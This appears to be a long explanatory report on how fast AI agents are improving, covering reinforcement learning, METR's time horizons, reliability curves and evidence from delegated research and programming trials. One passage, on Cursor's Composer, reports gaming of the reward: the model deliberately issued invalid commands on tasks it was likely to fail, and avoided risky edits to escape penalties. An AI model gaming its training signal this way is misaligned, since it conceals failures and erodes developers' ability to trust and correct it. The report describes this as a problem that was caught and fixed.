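These methods are the basis of an argument that developers need no fundamentally new idea to build much more autonomous agents. Pretraining produces a model that sometimes completes a task, and reinforcement learning makes it succeed most of the time. The more reliable model then occasionally succeeds at longer tasks, so developers can train it on those. Each round requires more tasks, better checkers and more computing power, all of which developers can buy. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, went further on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He said we should expect companies to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalled completely, because data on those tasks was easy and valuable enough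 to collect.

Evidence since 2024 supports this argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning. On three of four measures, including METR's time horizons, the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Developers also began letting models use more computing power per answer at about the same time, so reinforcement learning may explain only part of the difference.

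### Work that no program can check

Epoch AI also cautioned that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check answers. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before the change. If reinforcement learning improves models only at the kinds of work they are trained on, scaling it up will produce models that excel at programming but are still poor at most office jobs.

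Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. Some copies got rewards from an automatic checker, and others from a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The scores below are percentages, and the last column compares the model's replies to open-ended requests with those of another model.

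| Training prompts and reward | Maths | Programming | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, automatic checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Half maths and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on maths raised the programming score by 24 points, even though the data included almost no programming prompts, and it also improved the open-ended replies. But they remained far worse than the replies from the copy trained on chat. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, drawn from many subjects, did not close the gap and scored 30.3. These were small models answering single requests, so the result may not hold for large agents working for hours.

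The objection therefore holds for checkable tasks but is weaker against known methods in general, because reward models are also a known method. Developers can also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model applies to each piece of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes research in which combining rubrics with automatic checks worked better than using either alone. The limiting resource then becomes human judgement rather than computing power. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives the example of searching financial documents, where only an expert can tell whether a search was good and experts have too little time to score every attempt. Its method uses a small, fixed amount of expert judgement to build a reward that a program can apply many times.

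A model can also learn to cheat when its reward is only approximate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company that makes the programming tool Cursor trained its model on users' reactions. At first the company discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, and the model learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The developers caught and fixed both problems, which is encouraging, but they were working with software, where they could see when the model stopped editing, and the same evasion would be much harder to spot in a strategy memo.

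In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra thought it possible but unlikely that AI would become excellent at everything people turn into a training task and remain disappointing elsewhere, because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed and added that models are still held back where their judgement is poor or they can't check their own work well enough.

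### Learning on the job

Patel himself objected in June 2025 that models do not improve with experience as employees do. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts and choose clips for his podcast. They were mediocre at it and, unlike his human editors, did not get better. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by allowing each student only one attempt and giving the next student written notes on the mistakes, a method that would not teach any child to play, however good the notes were.

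Models can adapt within a session. Patel found that one gave better suggestions for an essay after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He doubted that written summaries could solve this problem outside programming. Even in programming, Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and he gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

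Patel turned this into a dilemma in an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). Companies were paying for custom training tasks to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this spending was pointless if models would soon learn such skills for themselves, and that if they wouldn't, human-level AI was not close. But a company can train a skill into a model once, at great expense, and then run any number of copies, so the training may be profitable even if models learn slowly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in reply to Patel's June essay. He also argued that people learn much as models do in reinforcement learning, by noticing what went well and adjusting. He thought AI's disadvantage was one of degree, because models needed more examples and were worse at judging their own results.

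A model can now learn from its work after release. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can update its model from users' reactions as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Each update requires billions of tokens of conversation and produces one model for everybody, so the model doesn't learn what an individual user likes.

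Most of the other evidence from 2026 concerns agents that keep notes or records while the model stays fixed. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from earlier problems, and another started fresh every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced copies were still ahead. Experience helped the agents reach good scores sooner but barely raised their final scores, possibly because a fresh copy could rediscover the useful lessons within half an hour.

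*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) used more realistic work. Professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, each series set in one job, and an agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best agent passed 47.7% of all the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each assignment it reached would score about the same (47% and 25%). So these results are not evidence that the agent improved as it went along, though later assignments may have been harder. Giving agents feedback and a second attempt raised the share of assignments they passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

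The best evidence against Patel comes from games. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents and college students could work out the hidden rules of 20 invented text games by playing them repeatedly. The rules were strange. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 5 model improved by 27 points between its early and late games, compared with 22 for the best student in each game. The best students still reached a slightly higher peak, 84 against 82, but each was the top scorer among 21 to 30 people. The students tried more varied strategies and were more likely to follow a bad game with a personal best.

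Some of the results support Patel's worry about summaries. With one model, keeping the full record of past games worked better than any method that condensed it into lessons or rules. In another case, an agent failed to make a gem from one combination of ingredients, then wrote itself a rule against many untested combinations, including one that would have worked.

Agents can evidently learn an unfamiliar task from a few attempts, so the saxophone comparison is too pessimistic. But these tests cover at most ten games or five assignments in a row, whereas Patel's standard was a video editor who has spent six months learning what one channel's audience likes. In November, he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", although he no longer thought this would hold AI back for long.

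## How long a task AI agents can complete, and how fast that is growing

If training keeps turning occasional successes into reliable ones, agents should be able to finish increasingly long tasks. METR has tracked this with its time horizons since March 2025, and in the following 20 months the longest horizon it measured rose from about one hour to 27 hours. Few measurements have shaped expectations of AI as much. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes how people use the time horizons, cites a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote that many people first encountered the argument for AI's importance through METR's benchmark.

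### From human working time to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks that a program could score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the longer tasks, making a trading simulation run 30 times faster on a graphics chip, takes about eight hours.

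To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and paid them bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. Its own staff did the tasks that last only seconds. The study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to very slow ones. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

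Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues counted a try as a success if it reached a threshold based on human performance, and fitted this curve to each model's results:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *h* and β are the values that best fit the model's successes and failures. β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is exactly one half.

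Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. Kwa and colleagues reported a 15-minute horizon for it at 80% success, which suggests that its β was close to 1. With β at 1, the formula simplifies to *h* / (*h* + *t*), so the model should succeed at about 20% of four-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks.

A 59-minute horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the rate on individual tasks varies. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

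METR also does not count a long list of short jobs as a long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. A straight line on such a plot means a constant doubling time. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizons doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). To extend the line back to 2019, they had to write 66 tasks of under a minute, because models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at everything longer.

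The causes of failure changed as well. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause and found that a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early. The comparison isn't clean because o1's failures were on harder tasks, but the drop in repeated actions matters because an agent needs to try something else after a mistake to complete long tasks.

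METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives its estimates for five models. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
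| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

On the new suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one. Counting only from 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. Part of this speed-up came from the change of tasks. The same models had different horizons on the new suite, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 falling by 35% and 57%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considered the new suite better overall.

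The third major version came in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That is about three and a half eight-hour days, less than the full working week described in news reports. If β is again about 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would finish a 40-hour task about 40% of the time.

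A simple check gives a similar rate. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, and slightly less if the best model came out some time before METR published. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon in November 2026 would have been about 7 hours.

A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about version 1.1, had already estimated growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. METR's results showed no slowdown by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

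### How solid the human times are

The method depends on knowing how long tasks take people, and METR's figures for this are much less reliable for long tasks than for short ones. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Estimates can be badly wrong; *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

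The November suite has not solved this problem, because its human times are also mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Measuring them would be a large project, since timing just two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study combined.

The horizon estimates also become less certain when a model solves nearly every task in the suite, because only a handful of tasks then determine where its curve crosses 50%. Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. As a result, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the lower end, compared with about 3 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a list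 of the method's limitations by one of its main authors, who had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Growth rates hold up much better than individual horizons. METR's original analysis treated each task's human time as exactly known and ignored people who had tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran it without those simplifications:

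- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.
- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours.
- If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

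It makes sense that the doubling time barely changes. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be twice as long too, and the line on the chart would move up without getting steeper. Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out such an error, because METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reported. If the estimates for long tasks were too high, horizons would have grown more slowly than reported. METR lists this as a possible problem for 2025, when the apparent acceleration depended on tasks that mostly had no measured times.

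The length of a task also depends on who does it. In a small comparison using real issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held for much longer tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's work, which is still useful but much less than half a week of an experienced engineer's output.

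### Other kinds of work

METR's time horizons mostly describe software work. When METR applied the same approach to other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at seeing what was on it. METR found similar exponential growth in several of the fields it studied, from very different starting points. In its list of limitations, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

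Many separate tests seem to agree on the trend, but their agreement seems to deserve less weight than it would if the tests were independent. A follow-up by Transformer's critic argues that they aren't, because many of them also rely on guesses about how long tasks take people, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models aggressively to do well on all of them. This objection isn't a reason to think that horizons in those fields are flat.

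Kwa and colleagues tested whether agents were improving more slowly on messy work. They checked each of their longer tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. Agents improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. However, this result covers only tasks with up to 8 features, and a large share of office work probably has more.

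The November 2026 update also included work that no program can score. Models did much worse on this than on coding and optimisation tasks, where they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. In one test, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The designs had improved, though. Newsroom America reports that METR called those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments when testing Opus 5.5 before its release.

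METR has no doubling time for judgement tasks because it has few of them and a rating such as "borderline" can't be converted into hours. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month figure therefore applies only to tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. METR acknowledges in its list of limitations that any task a program can grade could also be used for training, which makes it hard to write a gradable test that doesn't exaggerate how well models do on real work.

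### Whether progress is speeding up

The doubling time has fallen from seven months to under four. This apparent acceleration could mean that the doubling time dropped once and then stayed at its new level, or that it is still getting shorter. The two possibilities lead to very different predictions over a few years.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the earlier part of the record, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On METR's time horizons and two other measures, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models.

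Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. This result therefore fits a single drop in the doubling time better than a continuing one. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion about version 1.1. Four reasonable curves fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers a plain exponential because it fitted the 2019 to 2025 data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, but the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential, so the data can't rule out a ceiling. One argument for eventual acceleration is that an AI that could do any task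 a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

Some of the past growth may come from the scale used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this range in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it by early 2025, so models probably improved less over those two years than their horizons suggest. The later rise from one hour to 27 hours was entirely above this range, so the scale effect does not explain it.

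In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius is the same amount hotter. A small rise in a score could be a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. Lewis argues that we need such a scale to claim that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. Test results can support the claim that one model is better than another, but not that it is twice as good.

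Lewis is right that tenfold growth in time horizons doesn't make AI ten times as capable, and Fithian's easy stretch is a clear example of this distortion. But measuring tasks in hours of human work is still useful. A company deciding whether to give an agent three-day programming tasks needs to know whether the agent can finish them, which doesn't require a universal scale of intelligence.

### Extrapolating from 27 hours

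If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the number of months until they reach a given length is:

months = doubling time × log₂(target length / 27 hours)

A work month of 167 hours is about 2.6 doublings away, and a work year of 2,000 hours is about 6.2. The table shows when each would be reached at the recent doubling time and at the original one, counting from November 2026.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
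|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18.4 months (June 2028) |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 22.4 months (October 2028) | 43.5 months (July 2030) |

These dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in November 2026 was 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, every date in the faster column moves 4.3 months later. Measuring in experienced maintainers' hours instead of contractors' would move them 8 to 15 months later. Returning to the seven-month doubling time would delay the work-year date the most, by 21 months.

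The calculation holds only if growth stays steady. Companies would have to keep finding longer tasks to train on and the compute to run them, and a month-long task costs far more to attempt than a day-long one. The growth would also have to continue well beyond the range METR has tested, and most of the few long tasks in that range have estimated rather than measured times. Even then, the table would only give dates for a 50% success rate on software tasks with checkable answers, and many employers would need a much higher rate before they handed over a month of work.

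It isn't clear what a one-year time horizon would mean. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, while every task in METR's earlier suites was self-contained and none involved a conversation with a person. In its list of limitations, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project given the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole project without feedback. The tests can't distinguish between these two abilities, though the difference would matter a great deal to an employer.

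## How well agents do on real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Many tasks an employer would give an agent have neither, so a 27-hour time horizon is only indirect evidence of how an agent would handle them. Better evidence comes from companies that track what happens when their staff delegate work to agents, and from tests built on paid projects.

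### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, reports how often the company's agents finished delegated research tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

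OpenAI had described its method two months earlier in *Research acceleration* (2026), a report with the same main title. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for the November comparison.

These rates could overstate or understate what the agents can do. Researchers choose what to delegate, and they probably keep back tasks they expect an agent to fail. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate since March, so better choices could explain part of the rise. The rates also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably favours well-defined work. But a researcher who steps in isn't necessarily rescuing a failing agent, and may just have changed their mind about what they wanted. OpenAI reported in September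 that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents with some help finished at least 70% of these tasks.

Success also varied a lot by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). How much work someone could hand over to agents therefore depended heavily on which of these tasks they did.

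A 46% success rate can still save a lot of time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes and always catches a failure. Trying the agent first takes 20 minutes, plus the full three hours in the 54% of cases where it fails. That averages just under two hours, a saving of about a third. But if checking takes more than about 83 minutes, using the agent loses time on average.

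### Why real-work horizons look so short

Naam argued that the figures from OpenAI and Google prove that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Besides the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps at 80% success, he compared a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours with the same company data and got ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which imply real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

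A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates gives similar results. The table comes from fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| Horizon on delegated research | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon for October is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, but it doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents apparently became much better at long tasks while still failing a fair share of short ones. The 80% estimates are sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because they extend the curve well below two hours. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes.

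One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he used for the benchmark side of his comparison, may not be the ideal measure. The index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Replacing it changes little. If β is about 1 in METR's curve, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about 6.8 hours at 80%, which is still 34 times as long as 12 minutes.

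Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he called its secrecy irresponsible. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. But "leading" there means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, so nobody can convert the figure into a horizon. Anthropic would also need a very large lead to close the 33-fold gap, which would still be about sevenfold if its agents could handle tasks five times as long as OpenAI's.

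The objection about impossible tasks seems stronger. People sometimes give agents tasks that no one could complete, such as finding a bug that isn't there. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On METR's curve with β at 1, that would cut the measured 80% horizon, the one Naam chose, by 75%, but the 50% horizon by only 30%. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

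Much of the remaining gap may arise because the two sources use different people's working time. METR's horizons are mostly based on how long tasks take people new to the code. A 27-hour horizon measured that way equals 1.5 to 5.4 hours of an experienced maintainer's time, a range that includes the 2.2 hours in the table. If OpenAI's time estimates describe its own researchers, who know their code well, the two sources roughly agree at 50% success. They would still differ at 80%, but a modest share of impossible tasks could explain most of that difference.

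This weakens Naam's claim that METR's chart is wrong, because both sources may be measuring the same ability in different units. His practical point still holds, that a company handing over the work of experienced staff should expect an agent to manage a couple of hours of it about half the time, not several days.

### How reliability falls with length

For most work, a 50% success rate isn't good enough. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to estimate how long a task can be if an agent has to succeed 80% or 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is what we'd expect if a task is a chain of steps and a mistake at any one of them can end the attempt. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

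*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive material, with half of the attempts failing in every *h* hours of task length. For *h* = 27 hours, an agent has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. Turning the formula around gives the longest task an agent can do at a chosen success rate:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

For an 80% success rate, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322, so the horizon is about 8.7 hours. For 99%, the horizon is about 23 minutes. A manager who wanted 99% reliability would have to split a 40-hour project into about 100 pieces and have someone check each one.

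The model fits METR's data reasonably well, but Ord no longer thinks it is right. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which adds a number *k* for how the failure rate changes as a task goes on:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

This is Ord's original model if *k* is 1, but if *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into the task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord found that *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model, and usually close to 0.6. This convinced him, whereas a better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

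Agents' overall failure rate can fall as they work even if they don't become more reliable. If agents had a constant failure rate on each task but found some tasks much harder than others, attempts at the hard tasks would end early, and the remaining attempts would mostly be at easy ones. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks fit this explanation, since it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length.

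The table compares three curves for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, using 0.6 for *k* and 1 for β.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 36% |
| Hamilton's falling failure rate | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 42% |
| METR's logistic curve | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 40% |

The curves give similar success rates for a week-long task but very different 99% horizons. With these rounded values, METR's 99% horizon is about 12 times as long as Hamilton's, and Ord put the difference at 20 times. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly favours Hamilton's Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concluded that nobody really knows the 99% horizons, even though much useful work requires that reliability.

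Hamilton also estimated that *k* is about 0.37 for people. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. So an agent with a week-long horizon may not be equivalent to an employee who can work alone for a week.

Hamilton objects that METR's curve implies almost no errors on easy tasks, when real systems make some random mistakes however easy the task is. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) supports him. This benchmark has 544 text and image prompts that are easy to explain and straightforward to solve, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. A lenient score gives credit for a family if at least one of four attempts is right, and a strict score requires all four to be right. Across 12 representative models, the lenient score ranged from 98.5% to 100%, but the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

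These results look much like random slips. A model that gets each attempt right 98% of the time, independently of the others, gets all four right about 92% of the time, which matches the best model. At 66% per attempt, it gets all four right about 19% of the time and at least one right almost 99% of the time, close to the bottom of both ranges. The designers picked prompts partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so models are probably more reliable on ordinary simple questions. But an agent may take hundreds of simple steps in a day. With a 2% chance of error at each step, it would complete 100 steps without a mistake only 13% of the time, so it would usually have to notice and fix its errors to succeed.

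### Programmers working with AI

Agents may also help people a great deal without finishing whole tasks alone. METR measured this help directly by paying experienced open-source programmers to work on their own projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned them to do each task with or without AI.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers believed that AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). This is probably the best-known evidence that people's own reports of their productivity with AI are unreliable.

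METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed. Bowley complained that people were wrongly sharing the result for returning programmers as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

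The bigger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The study therefore lost the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI, so METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured. Some programmers also ran agents in the background while they did something else, which made the hours they recorded for each task hard to interpret.

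Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey METR published in May (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. They recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey covered different people from the trial, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains.

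An 18% time saving makes someone about 1.2 times as fast, well short of the threefold gain in the survey. The true speedup in late 2025 could lie almost anywhere between the two, and agents have improved a great deal since then. It is clearer that agents now speed people up than by how much, whereas in early 2025 they seemed to slow people down.

The value of that speed depends on whether the code is good enough to keep. Many programming benchmarks count a change as successful if it passes automatic tests, but maintainers also care whether code is readable, fits the existing design and will be easy to change later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a METR note on AI-written changes for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, which found that many changes that passed the tests would not have been merged into the main code. The researchers OpenAI interviewed in November similarly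 complained about "AI slop". A success rate based on tests therefore overstates how often an agent saves a maintainer from doing the work.

### Freelance projects and office documents

Programming tests get most of the attention, but two others cover a wide range of paid work. Their results suggest very different answers to how close agents are to matching professionals.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including work on architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI, which built the test with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. An agent gets the client's brief and has to produce everything the client asked for. Human evaluators then compare the result with the paid professional's work.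 The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

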